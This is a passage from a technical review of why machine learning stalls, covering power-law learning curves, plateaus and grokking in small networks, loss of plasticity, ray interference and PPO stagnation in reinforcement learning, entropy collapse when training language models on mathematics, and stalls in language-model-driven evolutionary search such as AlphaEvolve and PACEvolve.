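| 10 | 90% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

Early gains are much faster on the heavy-tailed task because a few situations account for most trials, but later gains are much slower. Halving the error takes four times as many trials with β = 1 and about 2,000 times as many with β = 0.1.

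Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same sum for a program that memorises labelled items. He argues that models with a fixed number of parameters normally have exponents of 1/2 or 1, whereas large neural networks have smaller ones, and conjectures that explaining this requires data of unbounded complexity. He tested the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words appeared only once. A power law described the error reasonably well at first, but a list of words is finite, and the error falls faster once it runs out.

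Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how a network's loss falls as its size, training data or computation grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain them by assuming that a task consists of separate skills, which networks learn starting with those most often useful. If the kth skill is useful with frequency proportional to k^(−(1 + α)), the loss that remains after a network has learned the first n skills is proportional to n^(−α). If each skill needs the same number of parameters, loss falls with network size as a power law with exponent α. If learning a skill requires a minimum number of examples, rarer skills need more training data, and loss falls with the amount of data as a power law with exponent α/(1 + α), as in Hutter's formula.

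Michaud and his co-authors tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to report whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on individual subtasks stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. The total loss still fell smoothly, as a power law, so a smooth learning curve can combine hundreds of individual plateaus.

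The evidence from language models is weaker. Across six models of different sizes, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.083, so each doubling reduced it by about 5.6%. A seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend. Predictions for a few pieces of text improved suddenly at a particular model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the predictions that improved gradually depend on several skills, though we would also expect gradual improvement if skills weren't discrete.

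Heavy tails also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of board positions follow a power law in games of Connect Four and Pentago played by AlphaZero, a game-playing program.

However, a skill's frequency alone may not determine how long it takes to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud's model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which the loss has the same exponent for steps as for parameters. This seems closer to published results, although the model also fails in some cases. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), the learner has to infer layers of hidden rules. Random variation obscures them until there are enough examples, which makes the learning curve S-shaped.

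### Errors that no learner can remove

Suppose 4% of the labels in a collection of photographs are wrong at random. A learner that identifies every photograph correctly will still disagree with the labels 4% of the time. No amount of training, data or computation can lower this irreducible error. It depends on the available information, though. Nobody can predict a coin toss better than half the time without information about it, but a high-speed video of the coin might allow better predictions.

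Noise can also change the shape of the curve above the floor. If labels are unreliable, the learner has to average over several examples of a situation instead of learning it from one. In Hutter's model with squared error, the curve then changes from exponential to proportional to 1/t when situations are equally frequent, but the power law for heavy-tailed frequencies keeps its exponent.

Other error floors can look the same as an irreducible one but still be lowered. In a version of Novikov's model with forgetting, a learner masters a new situation with probability w when it occurs and forgets a mastered one with probability u. Its success rate settles at w/(w + u), which is 90% if w is 0.9 and u is 0.1. Less forgetting would raise that rate. Noisy gradient estimates also create an error floor when the learning rate is constant, but that floor can disappear if the learning rate falls at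 a suitable pace.

### One shape from several mechanisms

Novikov concludes that at least three mechanisms can produce the same power-law curve. The first is heavy-tailed situations, and the second is a wide range of curvatures. If the two-weight example had many directions, with curvatures of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the loss would eventually fall in proportion to t^(−1/2), as in the heavy-tailed task with β = 1. The third is averaging over learners who each improve exponentially but at different speeds. The fast learners soon have little error left, so the slow ones account for more and more of what remains, and the average error falls by a smaller percentage at each step even though each learner's percentage stays constant.

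From this he argues that it is a mistake to infer a learner's internal structure from its learning curve. The argument is convincing when the curve is the only evidence, but experiments that change the task or the training method can reveal more. If rare situations are the cause, for instance, showing them more often should help. Novikov gives an example with four situations that occur with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. After five training examples, training at these frequencies gives an expected success rate of 82.9%, compared with 76.3% when all four are equally likely to be shown. After 20 examples, equal frequencies do better, with 99.7% against 97.6%.

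These calculations treat each situation as either mastered or not, independently of the others. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out transfer between skills, interference and generalisation. This is a serious omission for neural networks, which are useful largely because they can handle inputs they have never seen. A network that learns a general rule can master thousands of rare situations at once, so its error could fall much faster than a count of unseen situations would predict. Hutter calls his own model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the power laws.

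## Experiments on stalled neural networks

Researchers investigate why a network has stalled either by building a task in which little besides the suspected cause could produce a stall, or by changing one thing about a stalled network and seeing whether it starts improving again. Yoshida and Okada noted that plateaus are rare in modern training. They mention that using several output units or skip connections (which carry signals past a layer) makes plateaus milder, though neither choice fully determines whether one occurs.

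### A plateau made to order

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a lookup task. Each six-character base string had K possible answers, and a two-character selector determined which one was right. For example, K7Q2MD might have ten answers, and the selector 4X would pick out one of them. The best a network can do if it ignores the selector is to give each of the ten answers a 10% chance, for a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. A network that uses the selector can reduce the loss to zero.

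In every run, the loss fell to almost exactly ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for hundreds or thousands more, and then dropped to nearly zero. During the plateau, the network gave the K possible answers for a base string about equal probability, regardless of the selector.

A linear network stalled at the same loss and was still there after 30,000 steps. The other network eventually left this plateau, but the linear one cannot, because finding the right answer requires combining the base string and the selector nonlinearly.

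Sahasrabudhe tested seven explanations of the plateau. He measured its length as the number of steps until the loss fell to half of ln K.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from competing answers cancel out | The wait grows with the number of base strings | No relation |
| A barrier blocks the way down | More noise shortens the wait | Noisier training lengthened it |
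| The network solves base strings one by one | Some are solved halfway through the wait | None of 200 were |
| Wrong labels disturb the balance between answers | Wrong labels shorten the wait | With 20% wrong labels it was 16 times as long |
| More possible answers make the task slower | The wait grows with K | No effect when the number of examples stayed the same |
| Even a linear network can escape | Its loss eventually drops | It stayed at ln K |
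| More possible answers make the curvature more uneven | Unevenness grows with K | Inconclusive |

Sahasrabudhe acknowledges that the label result is confounded. A wrong label adds noise, but it also gives the network a false example of what the selector means, so the task became harder. The first test rules out only one prediction, about the length of the wait, and Sahasrabudhe still thinks that cancelling gradients explain why the slope is so small on the plateau.

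The wait depended on the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, it was about 1,600 steps whether each base string had 5 answers or 36. With 20,000 examples, it was about 3,950 steps.

Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise holds the network at a saddle point. At one such point, the downward direction was about 560 times shallower than the steepest upward one, so random steps seldom lined up with it. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 steps to 7,550, the opposite of what would be expected if the network had to cross a barrier. But a higher learning rate also makes every step larger, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Changing the batch size, the number of examples per step, isolates it better, but the evidence from those runs is weak. Batches of 32 needed 1.8 times as many examples as batches of 128, but batches of 512, which are the least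 noisy, also needed 1.25 times as many. Sahasrabudhe ran most settings only once, and for those with repeated runs, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22% and 71% of its mean.

The network was changing before the loss dropped. Shuffling the selectors between examples began to raise the loss about halfway through the wait, so the output had started to depend on them. Part of this lead is due to the thresholds, because the shuffling test detects a difference of 0.1, whereas for K = 20 the wait ends only when the loss has fallen by about 1.5. Still, with 20 possible answers, average accuracy was already 19% about three-quarters of the way through, compared with 5% for guessing, so the name "collective snap" slightly overstates how sudden the final drop was.

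It is unclear how far the pattern extends. Sahasrabudhe tried two selectors, each resolving part of the ambiguity, to see whether the loss would reach a second plateau as it fell. The loss dropped straight from ln 20 to nearly zero.

### Grokking

The training loss itself stalls in the selector task, whereas in grokking it falls early and only performance on new examples stalls. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022 in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. According to Sahasrabudhe, networks can memorise their training examples and then take orders of magnitude more steps to begin succeeding on new ones.

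A typical task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. A network can memorise the sums it has seen without being able to do any others. Nanda and colleagues later found that networks that had learned modular arithmetic represented numbers as waves, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. That method works for every sum, including those left out of training.

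For most of the run, the network was still learning, although someone looking at the training loss alone would think it had finished, or at the test score alone, that it had failed.

### Networks that become worse at learning

Those stalls end if training goes on for long enough. With loss of plasticity, the extra training can be what causes the stall.

Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-classification tasks, one after another, using photographs from the ImageNet collection. With standard methods, the networks became severely worse at learning new tasks. This differs from forgetting, in which performance on old tasks declines. They published the finding in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and then in *Nature* in 2024.

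Continual backpropagation combines gradient descent with small, regular resets that give selected parts of the network new starting values. It prevented the decline in learning in supervised experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment. The tasks were the same with and without the resets, so task difficulty cannot explain the decline. Hornby's age-layered method similarly added new random individuals to evolving populations.

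Loss of plasticity also matters within a single reinforcement learning run, because the data change whenever the agent's behaviour does. Earlier researchers had found that what an agent learns early can harm what it learns later, an effect they called primacy bias.

If past training affects future learning, a record of it might help predict which networks will stall. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested whether such a record improves predictions based on careful measurements of the network's current state. They trained small networks on 12 short tasks, which repeated, kept changing or conflicted with one another, and then trained all the networks on the same task. At four points during this last task, they copied each network, trained the copy for 100 steps on a new task, and recorded how much the copy's loss fell.

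They then tried to predict that fall. One model used 748 measurements of the current network, and another also used a compact summary of its history. Adding the history made the predictions 21.4% worse, with a 90% interval from 91.9% worse to 8.1% better. They had decided in advance to count only an improvement of at least 10%. The more flexible history models had overfitted, but a simpler summary didn't help either, and its error was 0.9% higher.

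This is weak evidence, because the test used only six training histories, and reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 200 to 280. The 100-step measurement also failed its first reliability checks and passed only after Hofmann and Mäder used stronger test manipulations and more repeats. A network's training history may well matter in ways that this experiment was too small to detect, but it most likely affected these networks mainly through the weights it produced.

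A run's history was more useful for forecasting further ahead. A second experiment used 1,560 small networks and forecast the final error of each run. After 12 of at most 240 passes through the data, the compact history model's forecast error was 30.3% lower than the error from using the current validation error as the forecast. After 48 passes, there was no clear difference.

### When behaviour decides the data

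A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training examples, so an agent that performs badly generates few worth learning from. In supervised learning, the supply of examples doesn't depend on how well the network performs.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, reduced this problem to two situations and two actions. The first action earns a reward in the first situation, and the second action earns one in the second. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities that the agent chooses correctly in each. One weight affects both situations, and raising it makes the first action more likely everywhere. Under ordinary training, J₁ changes at the rate

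2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ changes at the same rate with the subscripts swapped. The first term is what the agent learns from the situation itself, and the second is the damage done by learning in the other one.

Suppose J₁ starts at 0.2 and J₂ at 0.05. The agent then improves at the first situation, with J₁ rising at a rate of 0.044, and gets worse at the second, with J₂ falling at a rate of 0.003. By the time it has mastered the first, J₂ might be 0.01. The agent then chooses correctly in the second situation once in a hundred tries, and only those tries bring a reward to learn from, so J₂ rises at a rate of only 0.0002. If a teacher supplied the right action every time, the rate would be about 0.02, or 100 times higher. The total reward therefore climbs to about half its maximum, stays almost flat, and climbs again much later.

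Schaul and colleagues then removed the interference and the link between performance and data separately. To remove the interference, they gave each situation its own network or used a table instead of a network. To break the link, they chose actions at random during training or supplied the right answers. About 20% of the ordinary runs passed through a plateau where the total reward rose at a rate of 0.00001 or less, and each of these changes eliminated the problem. With eight situations, the agent typically learned a few at first and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the one before.

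This is a clean demonstration on a tiny problem. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the same thing might happen in video games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the skills of picking up pellets and avoiding ghosts could interfere with each other, but they did not test this. They also point out that many complex reinforcement learning tasks show no plateaus. For an agent that stalls, they propose training it on a fixed set of data or changing the network's size or structure. If the plateaus then disappear, interference of this kind was probably the cause.

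### Steps too large for the data

An agent can also stall because its behaviour changes too much from one batch of experience to the next. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent first acts in many copies of its environment, choosing actions according to its current policy. The program then takes many gradient steps on the data collected. The two phases then repeat.

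In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) treat one whole cycle as a single noisy step. If the steps are too large, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it, much as a constant learning rate keeps ordinary gradient descent from reaching the minimum.

One experiment used an agent that controlled 512 simulated robot bodies. After the agent stalled, the researchers loaded the saved network and continued training with a stronger constraint that kept each new policy closer to recent ones. Performance immediately began to rise again and reached the level of runs that had used the stronger constraint throughout. Loosening the constraint on a good agent lowered its performance to the stalled agent's plateau. The stalled network could evidently still learn, so loss of plasticity did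 not cause this stall. Tuning the learning rate could not make up for a constraint that was too loose.

More data per cycle also helps, because it reduces the noise. On Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks, agents with the usual settings stalled after less than 10 billion steps of experience, then got worse. With more than a million parallel environments, 512 times as many as before, the agents kept improving up to a trillion steps. About 65,000 environments seemed to be enough for the easiest set of tasks.

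Smaller steps are slower at first, so the best setting depends on how long the run will be. A researcher who tunes PPO on short runs will tend to choose settings that stall in long ones. However, all these tasks gave frequent rewards, and the remedy might not help an agent that rarely finds one.

### Policy entropy in language models

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to improve how language models solve mathematics and programming problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Many of these training runs improve quickly and then stall. The suspected cause is usually a loss of variety in the model's solutions.

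The standard measure of this variety is policy entropy. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

If four tokens each have a 25% chance, H is 1.39. If one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17. If one has a 100% chance, H is zero. Researchers average H over all the tokens in many responses.

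Cui, Zhang and colleagues studied 11 openly available models and three training algorithms in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Entropy fell towards zero in every case as performance rose. The first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73% of the entropy and brought 76% of the eventual gain. The two were related by

R = −ae^H + b

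where R is performance and a and b are fitted constants. When the entropy reaches zero, R equals b − a, and the formula allows no further gain. The two percentages are consistent with it. If entropy starts at 0.4, for example, a 73% loss takes it to 0.108, and the formula then predicts 77% of the total gain.

A good fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the stall. Performance rose steadily as entropy fell, and a simple formula can link almost any two quantities that change steadily. Such a formula might fit a child's height and the remaining life of the family car just as well, though neither affects the other.

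Successful training tends to reduce entropy, whether or not the loss of entropy does any harm, because correct solutions are usually the ones the model already finds more likely. If a model gives a correct solution with 80% probability and a wrong one with 20%, its entropy is 0.50. Rewarding the correct solution might raise its probability to 90%, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, prove more generally that reinforcing a response that is already likely enough lowers entropy, and discouraging such a response raises it.

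### Controlling entropy directly

To test whether it does harm, Li and colleagues built Entrocraft, a filter that keeps entropy within a chosen range. If entropy is too low, the filter discards the better-than-average solutions so that the model learns only from the worse ones, which raises entropy. If entropy is too high, the filter discards the worse ones.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on up to 400,000 mathematics problems. The baseline was GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each solution against the average of several attempts at the same problem. They also tested two older methods that preserve entropy. Clip-Higher loosens a limit on updates so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. Clip-Cov, from Cui's group, restricts the updates for some tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of test problems.

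| Method | MATH-500, after 100,000 problems | MATH-500, after 400,000 | AIME-25, after 100,000 | AIME-25, after 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 76.0 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Entrocraft | 76.9 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

GRPO gained little after the first 100,000 problems, while the methods that preserved entropy kept improving. The differences are modest. Entrocraft's gain of 3.1 points on AIME-25, a set of 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, amounts to about one more correct answer per attempt at the set.

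Cui's group had already reported gains from preserving entropy. The *Recipe* page for the training software verl lists average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Does falling entropy cause the stall?

These experiments are better evidence than a fitted curve because the researchers changed the entropy themselves and the gains lasted longer. But low entropy by itself does not seem to stop learning, since the schedule that worked best in Entrocraft ended with the lowest entropy. It let entropy fall from between 0.6 and 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. Holding entropy at 0.5 worked for the first 200,000 problems, but then entropy fluctuated sharply and performance dropped. Clip-Cov's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell late in training, from 79.7% after 300,000 problems to 77.5% after 400,000, as its entropy rose out of control.

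*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward, so the model learns to be more certain of its answers without being given the correct ones. If this improves reasoning, as the paper claims, some of the early fall in entropy may help make the model better.

Other evidence is correlational. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds higher entropy at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where models check or correct their own work. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models whose entropy has collapsed further are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. Neither finding shows whether the difference in entropy came first.

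Entrocraft is also confounded, because its filter changes which solutions the model learns from as well as the entropy. Li and colleagues conclude from their theory that a change in entropy is not directly tied to performance. Average entropy is a crude measure. A model that words one method in a hundred ways can have higher entropy than a model that uses three methods and words each in one way, but the second model is more likely to find something new.

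The most plausible reading is that losing entropy too early causes part of the stall, but much of the drop in entropy just accompanies learning. Low variety in an evolving population could likewise be a cause of the stall or a by-product of progress.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

The stall would have a simpler explanation if reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at what it could already do, because progress would then end once the model was reliable.

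*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued for this view using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model, the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, the trained model solves only the first problem, while the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each. Sean Luke used the same arithmetic to compare many short evolutionary runs with one long one.

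Yue and colleagues tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better than the base models when allowed few attempts at each problem, but worse when allowed many. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which one model learns from the solutions of a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning.

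Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL*, also in 2025. They trained a model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, with measures to keep entropy from collapsing, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. The disagreement is partly due to differences in training length and tasks, so both results could be right.

Whether training could take a model beyond its base was still unresolved in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claimed that it could if the problems came in a suitable order. Entrocraft indirectly supports the view that the training method matters. Its pass@32 on AIME problems was 46.7%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO, but the comparison did not include the base model.

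Pass@k alone cannot settle the question. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Large values of k therefore overstate the base model's ability unless someone also checks the reasoning. But a model may also fail 1,000 times in a row and still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so an apparently new ability may have been a very rare one, although for most practical purposes, going from one success in a million to one in two amounts to gaining a new ability.

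Rare successes are also hard to learn from, for the reason Schaul and colleagues identified. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and GRPO samples eight solutions, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.8%. When all eight fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore tends to improve performance on problems the model already solves occasionally, which looks like sharpening. Easier problems of the same kind might raise the success rate on the hard ones enough for learning to start, which is the most obvious way a curriculum could help.

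## Language models used to drive evolutionary search

Most random changes to a computer program break it. Language models trained on a lot of code can propose changes that at least make sense, so researchers have begun using them in place of random mutation. The best-known such system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, code that runs a program and scores the result. In each round, the system puts some of the better programs into a prompt, and the language model writes a modified version. The evaluator scores the new program, which can appear in later prompts if it does well. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can use results from earlier rounds only through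 the prompt.

Each program is usually a search method rather than a solution written out directly. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials. The test also gets harder during a run as the best solution improves. Methods that search broadly do well early on, while later ones have to make fine adjustments to a solution that is already good.

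OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, divides its programs among several mostly separate populations called "islands". Each island sorts its programs into a grid by features such as running time, and a new program competes only with the one already in its cell. At regular intervals, the islands send copies of their best programs to their neighbours. The grid and the islands are both meant to prevent premature convergence.

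### When the gains came

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to speed up planning programs, which look for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering packages by truck. A planner works faster if it has a good lower bound on the remaining cost. It can get one by keeping only a few facts about the problem, called a pattern, and solving that smaller problem exactly. OpenEvolve had to write a program that chooses the patterns.

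Phung and colleagues ran 100 iterations in each of seven planning domains. In every domain, most of the improvement came in the first five iterations. The best program appeared at iteration 9 in the Satellite domain, but at iteration 50 or later in the other six, two of which reached their best at iterations 90 and 99.

These late improvements are weaker evidence of continued learning than they seem. Even a blind search finds the best of its 100 attempts at iteration 50 or later about half the time. With seven blind searches, there is about a 7% chance that at least six would do this.

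The score was also a poor guide to how useful the programs were. It rose most, by 0.484, in Miconic, an elevator-scheduling domain. But the evolved program's patterns solved only 4 of the 30 larger test problems there, compared with 3 for single-fact patterns and 20 for a standard method that lists all useful patterns of up to three facts. In Satellite the score rose by only 0.009, but the evolved program's patterns solved 16 test problems, compared with 5 for single-fact patterns. An almost flat curve on small training problems can therefore accompany a large gain on harder ones.

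Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, ran a similar system for longer on problems in cosmology. In one, the program has to reconstruct the original distribution of matter in a simulated universe from the present one. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The best score rose from 0.752 to about 0.82 in the first 100 generations, each of which tested one new program. That was about 40% of the eventual gain in 9% of the run. Progress then slowed until a jump at around generations 600 to 650, and the run reached its highest score, 0.924, at generation 1,144 of 1,165.

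About 30% of the new programs in this run, or around 350, scored higher than their parents. Most of these programs did not raise the best score, because their parents were not the best programs. Many programs in a population can therefore improve on their parents while the best-so-far curve stays nearly flat.

On another problem, the score rose from 0.743 to 0.97 by generation 52, and the remaining 290 generations added less than 0.4%. That problem had little room left for improvement, but the first problem still had room when progress slowed, because a well-known human method already scored 0.933. The first, longer run never rediscovered that method. When Li and colleagues started a second run from it, the score reached 0.959 within 386 generations.

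Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of parallel processes in AlphaEvolve from 2 to 20 on one problem. Runs with more processes beat the best published result sooner but needed more calls to the language model in total. Adding processes can therefore make progress look faster when measured against time but slower when measured against money spent.

### Islands full of the same program

In several early MadEvolve runs, all the islands converged on nearly identical programs, and further evolution brought smaller and smaller gains. The islands were supposed to prevent this convergence. Copying programs between islands too often is an obvious cause. The prompts may also contribute. They include the best program found on any island as an example, so the model could make other programs more like it even if no programs moved between islands.

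Li and colleagues responded by adjusting how many programs moved between islands, how often they moved, and how strongly the search favoured options that had worked before. They also changed how often the model rewrote a whole program instead of editing part of it. Trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were enough to show whether the islands were collapsing. Li and colleagues give no before-and-after scores, so it is hard to know how much these changes helped.

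The instructions given to the model also affected the search. When Li and colleagues asked the model only to improve the program, it made small refinements that rarely escaped a local optimum. Asking for radically different approaches produced new kinds of solution sooner, while suggesting which parts to change made the results worse.

Using several language models can also add variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were usually worse but more varied. However, the cheap model alone could not find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem.

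### Prompts full of failed attempts

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute the stall to the search history in the prompt. Most attempts fail, so a prompt that records every attempt soon consists mainly of failures. Yan and colleagues hypothesise that this leads the model to propose more ideas of the same kind. The effect resembles the loss of policy entropy in reinforcement learning, except that the model's weights do not change.

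The PACEvolve system has three remedies. First, it keeps broad ideas separate from the experiments that test them, summarises long histories, and drops ideas that keep failing. Second, when progress slows, it returns to an earlier point in the search and discards what happened since. Third, it lets a stalled island borrow from a more successful one.

To decide when to go back, PACEvolve measures how much of the remaining gap each improvement closes:

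R = (s_old − s_new)/(s_old − r)

Here, s is the best error so far and r is the target. With a target of zero, reducing the error from 100 to 90 gives R = 0.1, and so does reducing it from 1 to 0.9. An iteration without improvement gives R = 0. The program keeps a running average of R that gives recent iterations more weight, and goes back when the average falls below a threshold. Using R avoids mistaking small late gains for a stall, but it requires a sensible target.

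Yan and colleagues tested the system on recovering the equation of a simulated oscillator from data. They ran each method ten times, with 1,000 iterations per run. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the error, so a value of −6 means one-tenth the error of −5.

| Method | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
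| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

PACEvolve's typical error with two islands was about a fifth of OpenEvolve's, but the errors of identical OpenEvolve runs differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The gap between the two averages is roughly one and a half standard errors, judging from these ranges, so it could be due to chance.

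Adding the remedies one at a time gives better evidence. Cleaning up the history improved the average and the best runs, as the explanation predicts, but the worst runs still made little progress. Yan and colleagues note that if the best idea so far is itself a local optimum, the clean-up never removes it. Going back to earlier points improved the worst runs but slightly harmed the best ones, because it left less time to refine good ideas. Borrowing between islands then improved the average again.

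In Yan's examples, runs that did not find a good equation early rarely found one later. Failed attempts may have made the prompts worse, or some runs may have started with an unproductive idea. Either way, restarting would help, as it did in Luke's comparison of short and long runs.

### A model that doesn't know enough

Clearing the prompt won't help if the model lacks the knowledge to propose a better solution. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DeepEvolve, a system that searches the web and scientific papers before it proposes a change, and that also fixes faulty code.

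They compared evolution with and without this research step on two tasks. One was to predict properties of molecules, and the other was to fit 26 to 32 circles into a square while making the sum of their radii as large as possible.

| Task | Starting program | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Circles | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

Without research, the best program on the molecular task after 100 iterations was one step from the starting program, and longer chains of changes produced nothing better. With research, the best program was five steps from the start, and the gain was four times as large.

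On the circle task, by contrast, evolution without research still achieved about 90% of the gain. Much of that gain was easy to get because the starting program was designed for exactly 26 circles and often produced invalid arrangements for other numbers.

Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, a preprint from September 2026, combine missing knowledge with the problem of misleading prompts. If a model lacks specialised knowledge, its early attempts will contain mistakes, and putting them back into the prompt may reinforce those mistakes. By Bayes' rule, adding earlier attempts to a prompt multiplies the chance of the best solution by

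P(attempts | best solution)/P(attempts)

If the model has a 2% chance of writing the best solution, and the attempts in the prompt are a fifth as likely to accompany that solution as they are in general, the chance falls to 0.4%. The formula is always true, but it doesn't show that earlier attempts are misleading. If they contain useful steps, the ratio is above 1 and the chance rises.

Lu and colleagues tested this mainly on a chip design problem in which a program places components so that the wires between them are short. The language model wrote schedules for the program's learning rate. They report that with a small model of 8 billion parameters, evolution did worse on average than asking the model repeatedly. The difference was slight for OpenEvolve. After 16 attempts per chip, which is a very short evolutionary run, repeated asking had the better result on 9 of 16 chips and OpenEvolve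 on 7.

A comparison using the much stronger GPT-5.5 fits their explanation better. Codex, a coding agent that used GPT-5.5 to revise its own programs, did worse than plain sampling from GPT-5.5 on 12 of the 16 chips. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the revisions may not be the only cause.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to train the small model on its own best programs during the search. The system keeps an archive of good programs, removes near-duplicates, and regularly adjusts the model's weights to make similar programs more likely. They trained the model on four chips and tested it on all 16, where it reduced wire length by an average of 1.54% compared with settings chosen by people. GPT-5.5 achieved a 1.64% reduction without this training. The trained model did better than GPT-5.5 on the four training chips but worse on the other 12.

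One of their tests on GPU kernels, short programs that run on graphics processors, shows this more clearly. The small model made a kernel about 1.27 times as fast as the standard version, and OpenEvolve only raised this to 1.28. Training the small model raised it to 4.55, and GPT-5.5 reached 4.54 without this training. The stall at 1.28 was therefore due to the small model, not the task.

Missing knowledge can't fully explain every stall. The cosmology method that MadEvolve failed to rediscover was well known, and the language models' training data probably included descriptions of it. Li and colleagues conclude that their system is better at refining an existing method than at recalling a different one. A model may therefore need a prompt that draws out the relevant knowledge, which could be part of what DeepEvolve's research step does.

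### Who chooses the baseline

DeepEvolve, PACEvolve and the training method from Lu and colleagues were all presented with evidence that ordinary evolutionary search stalls. In each case, the researchers who proposed the remedy also ran the search it was meant to beat. Because AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, Liu and colleagues used an open-source reproduction.

This gives the researchers more reason to tune their own system than its rivals, though it doesn't make the comparisons dishonest. Yan and colleagues used the same main language model and number of iterations for the evolutionary systems in the table, but they ran OpenEvolve with its default settings. Li and colleagues found that unsuitable settings can cause a collapse, so some of the benefit credited to a new method might disappear if someone tuned the old one. Phung and colleagues, who used OpenEvolve as a tool and had no competing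 system to promote, found new best programs as late as iteration 99.

Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *From Search to Signal*. They also trained the language model during the search, but rewarded it for programs that the search kept and was likely to use again as parents. They compared six versions of one system, including one without training, all using the same base model, the same number of responses and seven runs per task. Their method had the best average result on three of four tasks. However, the 95% intervals for the difference between their method and another training reward, which they had adapted themselves, included zero on all four tasks.

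### Agents and human experts

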